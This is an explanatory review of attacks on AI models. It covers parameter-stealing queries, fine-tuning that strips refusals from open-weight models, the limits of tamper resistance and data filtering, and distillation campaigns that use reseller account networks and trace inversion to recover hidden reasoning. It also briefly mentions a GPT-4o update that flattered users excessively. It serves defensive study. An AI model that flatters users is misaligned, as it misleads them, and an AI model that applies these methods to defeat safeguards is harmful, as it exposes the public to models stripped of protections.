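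"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes how researchers, with OpenAI's permission, recovered the last layers of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. The models' hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the hidden dimensions of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They did not try to recover the whole last layer of one version, which they estimated would cost about $2,000.

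That layer is a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA, it has about 131 million of the 7 billion parameters, or just under 2%. OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defense Carlini and colleagues had suggested was to prevent customers from adjusting scores and seeing log-probabilities in the same query. The attack then takes more queries but is still possible, because an attacker who can adjust the scores can work them out by watching which token comes first. The most efficient method of this kind took 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were visible.

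Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than one layer, because the layers below are nonlinear. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, offered another explanation based on a toy model. In one example, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in a matrix below the last layer could change without affecting any output, because the inputs never used them. Querying could not recover those parameters. This prevents only exact extraction, since an attacker who filled them in with arbitrary numbers would still have a copy that gave identical answers.

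Later researchers have made progress on the inner parts of language models by assuming much better access. Most language models are transformers, which contain attention heads that control how much each part of the input contributes to the result. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved that someone can recover a single head exactly with about d<sup>2</sup> queries, where d is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. For two-token inputs, the head's calculation reduces to the logistic regression formula, which the attacker can undo to get linear equations and solve them. When several heads are combined, different parameters can produce identical outputs, so exact recovery is impossible without further assumptions.

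The other main component of a transformer is the feed-forward block, which processes each token's numbers separately. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (August 2026) reconstructed blocks or parts of blocks from the open-weight models Qwen, Llama and Gemma. When the blocks ran at high precision, the typical error in the reconstructions' outputs was below 1%. At the lower precisions common in practice, errors stayed below 5%, but none of those reconstructions reproduced every stored weight.

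*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) describes an attack on a simpler kind of block in small image classifiers. By estimating how sharply the block's output curved as its input changed, Hasan and Vassilev approximately recovered most of the directions of its first-layer weights with 8,193 queries. They fitted the remaining parameters with more queries and put the reconstructed block into the original classifier, which then gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images.

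In both studies, the attacker could feed numbers directly into one block and read what came out. A customer of a hosted model can only send text to the first layer and see the output of the last. Shi and Fu wrote that working out a block's responses from the model's final output "remains unsolved". Their experiments show that a block has little secrecy once someone can query it directly, but they do not give customers a way to get that access.

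Recovery is harder still when the attacker sees only the model's final choice. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that a single unit that is almost always active can block such an attack, because the attacker needs to observe the unit switching off, which becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made one slow step of the attack several orders of magnitude faster, but its tests used small networks such as LeNet-5, a 1990s design for reading handwritten digits.

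Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, combined parameter recovery with training on the original's labels. On two tiny artificial networks, their copies agreed with the originals on about 99% or more of new inputs. On two networks that sorted photographs into ten categories, agreement was only 56% and 58%, even though the researchers used internal information that a real attacker would lack. Even high agreement did not mean they had recovered the weights, since many different sets of weights can produce the same labels.

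Shi and Fu cite an earlier attack that recovered a network with 1.2 million parameters from its numerical outputs. The largest LLaMA model that Carlini and colleagues tested had 65 billion parameters, more than 50,000 times as many, and they recovered only its last layer.

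## Safeguards inside a model the user has downloaded

An open-weight model is the AI product most like a film on a disc. The developer may have built in safeguards to stop the model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests. These safeguards are in the same file as the rest of the model, on a computer the user controls.

### The four premises applied to a model

Premise 1, that the device must hold what it needs to decrypt the content, applies even more strongly to a downloaded model than to a DVD, because the parameters arrive unencrypted and the user doesn't need to find a key. A company that hosts a model can check who is asking and block dangerous questions and answers. But as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, neither measure can constrain someone who runs the model directly. If a developer publishes a filter with the model, the user can leave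 it switched off, so only a safeguard that is part of the parameters has any chance of lasting.

Premise 2, that the output must leave the protected path, matters much less here because a model on the user's own computer has no protected path. The user already has the whole program and doesn't need to record its output. The argument therefore depends on the user's control of the device rather than on the analog hole, as it did for the hobbyists who modified their PlayStations.

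As for premise 3, the number of users is large, and only one of them needs the skill to remove a safeguard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, had over 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

That user can then publish the altered model, which is premise 4. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned (further trained) thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues describe the same division of labour that Schneier saw among hackers, in which a professional team strips out the safeguards and ordinary users download the result. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) was written for the safety organisation Concordia AI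 and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Every copy of a model is identical, so a method that works on one works on all. The altered file is a program, not a recording, so it can answer questions nobody had thought of when the team released it.

The developer cannot recall any of these copies. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after finding that it made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI could not have done the same with downloaded copies of gpt-oss. Premise 4 is weaker in one respect, however. Almost any computer can play a pirated film, but Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

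### Hidden and absent capabilities

A model may fail to explain something dangerous either because its developer trained it to refuse or because it never learned the subject. Someone who only types questions may not notice the difference, but it matters a great deal to someone who can alter the model's parameters.

Language models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, when they learn to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers usually add refusals afterwards by fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, cites evidence that this training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. Further training can remove the refusals. A capability hidden in this way is like an encrypted film supplied with its key, because the attacker only has to uncover what the developer has already provided.

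A capability that the model lacks is more like a film that the studio left off the disc. Leaving out the film would be no use to a studio, but very few users of a general-purpose model need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so the model's developer can leave that subject out and still have a product to release.

A DVD player cannot recreate a film that isn't on the disc, but a model's owner can train it on a missing subject, given suitable texts and enough computing power. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. They think developers can only hope to make harmful changes burdensome enough, a property known as tamper resistance. This protection is limited because an attacker willing to spend as much as the developer did could train a new model without safeguards.

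### Training a model to resist tampering

In 2024 researchers tried to make hidden capabilities harder to uncover. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, started with a model that already had an ordinary safeguard. Their method, TAR, repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model, checked how far the unwanted ability had returned, and adjusted the original parameters so that the same attack would achieve less. In symbols, it looked for parameters θ that minimised

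λ<sub>TR</sub> · E[L<sub>TR</sub>(attack(θ))] + λ<sub>retain</sub> · L<sub>retain</sub>(θ).

The first term is the average success of the simulated attacks, and the second is the damage to the model's performance on harmless text. The two λs are the weights on these terms.

The choice of L<sub>TR</sub> was crucial. With one version, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack (a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters), and the simulated attacker quickly recovered. With another, the model resisted the whole simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the method against up to 26 attacks, including many they had not used in training, and reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

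Two other teams found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of defences against fine-tuning often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but that the best defence lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders attacked it. Without any fine-tuning, Kuo, Smith and Yadav raised the success rate of attacks on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, May 2026).

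SDMI's watermarks had failed similarly, when outsiders attacked them in ways their designers had not prepared for. These results don't rule out a training method that can lock away a capability, but they give little reason to rely on one.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the capability out of the model. They compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could help someone make a biological weapon, then searched their training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. Their stricter filter removed every match, which eliminated 8.42% of the documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small language model to review the matches in the final stage and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

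They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filters, and tested them on the subject. The standard multiple-choice test was a poor measure, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text quickly wore away one of those later safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. One would expect this if the knowledge was missing from the filtered models, since harmless text cannot bring out knowledge a model doesn't have.

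O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability in tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area. But the models were weak for their size, and the filters discarded many harmless documents, so a more capable model might lose some ability that these tests would not detect.

Filtering did not protect against missing knowledge being supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the summary of a particular scientific paper. Given the summary, the filtered models did well. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, blocked these answers. However, no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together.

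A user who can find the right paper can simply read it if the answer is in a single paragraph, but may still need help choosing among hundreds of papers or combining them. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that nobody, to their knowledge, had tested whether the same holds for large models.

### What an attacker could get from gpt-oss

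Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that an attacker could remove the model's safeguards and measured how dangerous it would then be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who has technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch.

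The team reduced refusals to nearly zero with no loss of ability. It then trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking exercises. The main comparison was with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss narrowly beat o3 on one of four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it did about as well as o3.

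The altered model was also only slightly better at biology than the best open-weight models already available. Its real lead was probably even smaller, because Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same extra training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High.

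This is a respectable answer because it accepts all four premises. OpenAI could publish the model without a lasting safeguard if the model had no very dangerous abilities to guard. But the answer applies to one model at one time, and OpenAI was judging its own product. A more capable model might fail the same test, and if someone later finds a better way to draw out the abilities of gpt-oss, copies will already be in circulation. Such tests are still uncommon, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

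The study also seems to provide evidence against filtering. OpenAI had screened gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half, yet the model did as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. This result conflicts less with *Deep Ignorance* than it appears to, because a model can learn a great deal from half the texts on a subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove them all, which meant losing many harmless ones.

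### How much does it cost to put the knowledge back?

Research in 2026 confirmed that filtering works selectively, but lowered the estimates of how much protection it gives. In January, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, removing individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. Removing words and phrases made the model slightly worse at biology but not noticeably worse at less related subjects.

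The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine a model learns when its training data contains none, but not how much medical text it would take to teach the model later. In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reported that a filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi raised that number about twentyfold by training the model, at regular intervals during pretraining, to get worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. Even so, 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining, were enough to undo the protection. They call both figures small.

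These figures are far from the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies measured different things. That paper tested models with expert questions about a narrow field. A model can get better at predicting medical articles partly by learning their vocabulary and style, which probably takes much less text than learning the facts. The models also differed in size and training, so neither result is a general measure of how long the effects of filtering last.

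The best evidence on the cost of undoing such a safeguard comes from models that work on proteins instead of language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but stayed about as good at everything else, and the gap widened as the models grew. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins closed the gap. For the largest model, this took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations) and cost $47 to $79 in rented computing time. Pretraining took about 5,700 exaFLOPs by the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token, so restoring the ability took at most 0.4% as much computation.

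Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that someone could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100, based on the computing time for the longest attack in that study. *Deep Ignorance* describes its models as still resistant after that attack, so a full recovery might cost more, but hardly enough to deter anyone with a serious purpose.

The $100 estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable texts, and O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining them may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. The dataset they used for their own attacks was part of a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and it contained only relatively harmless material. Assembling truly dangerous texts would take expertise that many attackers lack. Protein sequences are easier to obtain, because most of the relevant ones are public.

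Premise 4 makes all these costs less reassuring, since only one person has to pay them. A twentyfold increase from $5 to $100, or from $50,000 to $1 million, doesn't stop people who download the finished result. But the thousands of altered models already in circulation are mostly evidence about removing refusals, which many people want to do for harmless reasons. Someone who restored a model's knowledge of biological weapons might prefer to keep that secret.

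### Narrow knowledge and general skill

Filtering the training data is an open-weight developer's best reply to premise 1, because it keeps knowledge out of the file the user receives. It works best for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of the training texts. Maiwald and colleagues found that a model trained without data on one family of viruses did not readily make up for the gap using data on other families. This is encouraging, because filtering would be almost pointless if a model could work out the missing facts from related ones.

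O'Brien and colleagues doubt that the same approach can remove a general tendency, such as writing abuse. Models trained on data with toxic text removed have sometimes been easier to prompt into producing toxic text than ordinary models. Writing abuse requires no special facts, and a model may need to have seen examples of it to recognise and reject it.

General skills are an even harder problem, because a programmer needs much the same knowledge to find and repair a software flaw as to exploit it. A developer could remove every text about software flaws from the training data, but the model would then be a poor programmer, and programming is one of the main things people want models for. Casper and colleagues list separating attack from defence in computer security as an open question. With skills like these, the developer is in the same position as the studio, because the customer wants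 the thing that needs protecting.

Even perfect filtering of narrow knowledge probably also protects less as models improve. A model that reads and reasons better can make better use of whatever documents a user gives it.

### Encrypted weights on the user's machine

Instead of releasing open parameters, a developer could copy the design of a protected film player. The user would download an encrypted model, and a sealed part of the processor would hold the key, decrypt the parameters and run the model. The user could ask questions and read the answers but not fine-tune the model or switch off its refusals. Tse and colleagues consider such designs promising in principle but say nobody has yet demonstrated them on the largest models. Casper and colleagues expect them to be useful only in niche applications, because the designs need specialised hardware that many users could not afford.

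This brings back premise 1 in its original form. The key is inside a machine that belongs to the potential attacker, so security depends on how well the chip protects it. Giving each chip a different key would stop a break on one machine from working on the next, but this would not help much because anyone who extracted the parameters from a single chip could publish them. A delay is also less useful here than it is to a film studio. A film earns most of its money within a few months, whereas a model that can help build a weapon remains dangerous until defences improve or equally capable models are freely available anyway.

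Two things favour the developer. First, the largest models run on expensive processors, mostly in data centres, so there might be thousands of identifiable owners instead of millions of anonymous ones. The developer could inspect their machines or hold them to a contract. Second, a film player has to show the whole film, but the sealed chip sends out only the model's answers and never has to reveal its parameters, so a camera pointed at the screen does not capture them.

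Other designs withhold part of what the user needs to run the model alone. The developer can keep some of the model's layers on its own server, just as a software company can withhold a critical part of its program. However, attackers have easily reconstructed small missing portions, and Casper and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand how the difficulty of reconstruction grows with the size of the model or the share withheld. The constant traffic between the user's machine and the server also slows the model down.

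With homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, the user could run a model that stayed encrypted throughout. Only the developer would be able to encrypt the questions. But existing systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters in practice, and gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times larger.

All these designs remove most of what makes open-weight models useful. Researchers could not examine the parameters, a hospital could not adapt the model to its own records, and nobody could use a split or homomorphically encrypted model without a connection to the developer. Casper and colleagues do not count these designs as open-weight releases and suggest them only as a step before one. Z.AI took a simpler approach with its model GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access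 through its own servers, where it could still decide against publishing the parameters. It published them only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

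## Copying a hosted model by training on its answers

Premise 1 does not apply to a company that keeps its AI model on its own servers, because customers hold neither the parameters nor a key to them. Premise 2 still applies, because customers pay for answers and must receive them. Distillation, in which a rival poses as a customer and trains another model on those answers, is the closest AI equivalent of filming a screen. In both cases, the copier takes only what every paying customer receives and does not have to break into anything.

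### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that distillation traditionally meant training the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible output. A teacher that rates Canberra at 90% and Sydney at 9% as the capital of Australia gives a student more to learn from than the single word "Canberra". Customers of a hosted model usually see only text, so the term now also covers training on that. The procedure has four steps:

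1. The copier chooses a skill, such as repairing software, and collects many prompts that call for it.
2. The copier sends the prompts to the teacher and saves each one with its answer.
3. The copier discards bad answers, for instance by running the repaired software and keeping only the repairs that work.
4. The copier trains the student to give the saved answers.

The training in step 4 adjusts the student's parameters to make each token of a saved answer more likely. In symbols, it reduces

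−[ln p(y<sub>1</sub> | x) + ln p(y<sub>2</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>) + …],

where x is the prompt, the y's are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives each token after seeing everything before it. A token the student rated at 10% adds 2.3 to the total, and one it rated at 90% adds only 0.1. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have written something different. The student can be smaller than the teacher and have another design, because the copier wants similar behaviour and not the same parameters.

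A copier can also use the teacher as a judge. The student attempts a problem several times, the teacher grades the attempts, and training makes the student more likely to give answers like those that earned high grades.

Distillation is cheap partly because a good answer often costs more to find than to copy. AI companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, its developer has to pay for about 1,000 attempts to collect ten good solutions. If training then raises the success rate to 90%, a rival can get ten good solutions from the model with about eleven queries. But if the rival wants to solve problems that the model cannot, it has to pay to find those solutions itself.

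### The campaigns Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using answers from its Claude models to improve their own. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
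| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, and image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, and use and coordination of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to its post, the companies went through resellers that ran huge networks of accounts, one with more than 20,000 at once. The resellers mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. The average works out to roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach.

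Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Unlike someone who films a screen and gets a copy of one film, a distiller can keep copying a hosted model as it improves.

Anthropic said it was highly confident in all three accusations. It cited internet addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, similar observations by other companies, and it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. But it published its conclusions without the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused. The US government has since made similar accusations, in a joint September warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models'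 secrets, intel agencies warn*).

Anthropic's post includes no reply from the three companies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. The ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique. The ministry is right about the technique, and Anthropic's post also says that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. But that point does not address the charge that the three companies used false accounts.

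It is much less clear how far the answers improved the companies' models. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek made by far the fewest exchanges, although its models are among China's most powerful. This is a good reason not to treat the number of exchanges as a measure of benefit. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and DeepSeek may have also trained on answers from other models. Even 150,000 exchanges can be a lot of training data if the prompts are well chosen.

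### Why providers hide reasoning traces

Many recent models work through a problem in writing, producing a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. If the answer to a problem about vectors is −1/3, the answer alone gives a student model only the correct result. The trace also shows how to turn the problem into equations, solve them and check the solution, and the student can use those steps on other problems.

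Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls reasoning traces a prime target for distillers. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, gives Anthropic's measurements of how much the traces help, using student models trained on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, a student trained on full traces scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Full traces therefore added 8.6 points over summaries. Measuring the whole benefit of distillation would require the student's score before training.

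OpenAI ran a similar comparison, described in 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). It trained copies of the same student model on either raw reasoning or the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copies trained on raw reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

Providers therefore show customers a short summary of the trace or nothing. They also hide the trace because it can contain private information or the provider's confidential instructions to the model. But honest customers can then no longer check how the model reached its answer.

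Distillers have responded by trying to get the hidden traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an operation, under way by early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) reported that customers could recover reasoning that providers had sent them in encrypted form.

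### Reconstructing a trace from the answer

A copier may not need the model's real reasoning trace. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write a plausible trace from the question, the final answer and the summary of the reasoning, a method they call trace inversion. Their main target was GPT-5.4 mini, a hosted OpenAI model that shows only summaries of its reasoning.

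The researchers began with a surrogate, a different model whose full traces anyone can read. They asked it 10,000 public questions on mathematics, science, programming and logic, and saved its traces and answers. Another model then condensed each trace into a summary in the style of GPT-5.4 mini's summaries. The researchers used these 10,000 examples to train an inversion model to write the full trace from the question, answer and summary.

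Next they asked GPT-5.4 mini a separate set of 10,000 questions for $173.28, or less than two cents each. The inversion model expanded each answer and summary into a long synthetic trace. Finally, they trained a student model to write the synthetic traces followed by GPT-5.4 mini's answers. The $173 covers the queries but not the computing needed to run the surrogate and train the other two models.

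Nobody outside OpenAI can check these traces against the real ones, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with visible traces. With a much weaker surrogate, the synthetic traces were 81% as long as R1's on average. They scored 53 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many words two texts share. Some of that overlap is expected because any two solutions to the same problem share many words, and a model with no training in inversion scored 35. Zhang and colleagues argue that accuracy matters little as long as the traces make the student better.

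They tried the method with two surrogates. The strong one was R1 itself, which performs about as well as GPT-5.4 mini. The weak one was a version of R1 with only 1.5 billion parameters. The results below are for the student Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. The tests are MATH500 (competition mathematics), JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics problems) and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks).

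| What Qwen was trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |
| Synthetic traces, weak surrogate | 73.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |
| Strong surrogate's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
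| Synthetic traces, strong surrogate | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
| *GPT-5.4 mini itself* | 91.4% | 85.1% | 66.9% |

Training Qwen on GPT-5.4 mini's visible answers made it worse, and much worse when the summaries were included. Hiding the reasoning traces therefore stopped the simplest form of distillation from working. Inversion turned the same answers and summaries into useful training data, at least for mathematics and science.

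The benefit with the weak surrogate was small, however. Training on the synthetic traces raised Qwen's score by 3.3 points on JEEBench and 2 points on MATH500, and its programming score fell. Zhang and colleagues emphasise a larger gap on JEEBench, where Qwen scored 31.6% with synthetic traces and 19.7% with the surrogate's own traces, but most of that gap exists because the surrogate's traces made Qwen worse than it was before training. The MATH500 gain amounts to ten questions out of 500 and could be chance, since the paper reports both 76.0% and 77.6% for what appears to be the same experiment with the strong surrogate.

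With the strong surrogate, Qwen improved much more, but mostly because R1's own traces were already good training data. On JEEBench, Qwen scored the same with synthetic traces as with R1's. A second student, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did better with R1's traces on both MATH500 and JEEBench. In those cases the copier gained nothing by paying for GPT-5.4 mini's answers. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and expect inversion to help most when the teacher is much stronger than any surrogate the copier has.

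The tests with R1 as the teacher give a better idea of how much protection hiding a trace provides, because they include students trained on the real traces. Those traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score by 15.4 points. Synthetic traces made with the weak surrogate raised it by 8 points, about half as much. When the inversion model received the question and answer but no summary, the gain was only 1.4 points. On this test, a provider could therefore have prevented most of the leak by withholding the summaries too.

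Those tests also show that secrecy was not the main reason the student fell short. Even when trained on R1's real traces, Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench, about half of R1's 87.1%. A model with 7 billion parameters probably could not have matched R1 by training on 10,000 examples, whatever they contained.

More examples helped. With the strong surrogate and 15,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen reached 80.8% on MATH500, nearly halfway from its original score to the teacher's. On JEEBench it rose only to 44.5%. Zhang and colleagues used at most 25,000 queries, while one public collection of reasoning examples contains 1.2 million. At the price they paid, 1.2 million queries would cost about $21,000, which any established AI company could afford. Their experiment shows that answers and summaries leak useful information about hidden reasoning. However, no student in it came close to copying its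 teacher, and it doesn't show how close a larger student with more data could come.

### How far students trail their teachers

Companies accused of distillation train much larger student models, and combine the teacher's answers with their own data and research. People usually measure these companies' progress by how many months behind they are. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, quotes Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, who puts the US lead at six to 12 months and thinks rivals can stay that close for 5 to 10% of the spending. Both figures are his estimates, made in support of a bill.

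The American lead may be shorter in some fields. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It cited an American developer's finding that a new open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

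Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu of distilling the cyber skills of leading US models. But few people could query Mythos Preview, so Zhipu is unlikely to have matched it just by collecting its answers. Zhipu probably used answers from other models, its own training, or both. We can't tell which from the number of months between the models. Sokhansanj wants the US government's AI testing centre to study how much distillation contributes, and whether a copier could do equally well using models that anyone can already download.

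The best sign that distillation matters is a reported delay at Z.AI after distillation became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the company had planned to release a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters in November but was behind schedule. An unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. This is thin evidence, because it comes from one anonymous source and large AI projects are often late. Z.AI also released a smaller model that month, and said a new design made it as good as models three or four times its size.

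If the safeguards did cause a delay, it could be worth a lot to the teacher's owner. New models replace old ones every few months, so a hosted model earns its money quickly, as a film does. A copy that arrives a year late competes with the teacher's successors. For safety, a delay is useful only if people use it to prepare. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both warn that distillers copy a teacher's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible because a distiller collects useful answers and has no reason to collect refusals.

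### Defences and their costs

Macrovision's pulses worked because a video recorder reacted to them and a television did not. One defence against distillation is meant to work similarly, so that a person reading a reasoning trace still gets the right answer but a student model trained on it learns little. In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which changes the words a teacher model chooses as it reasons. Zhang and colleagues explain that the resulting traces still lead to correct answers but are deliberately hard to imitate.

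This helps a provider that shows its traces, but it does nothing against trace inversion, which starts from the teacher's answers rather than its reasoning. To disrupt inversion, a provider would have to make the answers worse, and customers need them to be right. A provider can limit the damage by changing its answers only for suspected distillers, as the US agencies recommend. But an honest customer who looks suspicious would then get a worse answer, perhaps without knowing it.

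Other defences try to identify the distiller, which is rarely possible from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which many ordinary customers might write. Tens of thousands of variations on that prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, are easier to notice. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that every distillation method it lists also has harmless uses, which makes detection hard.

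Providers that find such a pattern close the accounts. According to 新智元, OpenAI has been closing whole networks of them, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week. The resellers' other customers also lose access, and some may not have known they were sharing a service with distillers.

Rate limits restrict how many answers each account can collect, but distillers can compensate by opening more accounts. If the provider closed every account after 100 requests, the 10,000 queries in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would need 100 accounts, and the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported would need 160,000. Rate limits therefore hinder huge campaigns much more than small ones. They also hinder honest customers with large projects.

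Identity checks make each new account harder to get. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the kinds distillers had used most often. These checks require customers to give up some privacy, and they do not stop a reseller who recruits real people to open accounts.

A watermark in a model's text can help show that someone trained another model on it. The provider makes its model favour certain words, too slightly for a reader to notice, and checks whether the suspected student model has the same preference. Like a forensic watermark in a film, this identifies a copier without preventing the copy. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such a mark would survive trace inversion and the training that follows. The provider would also need a court or government willing to act on the evidence.

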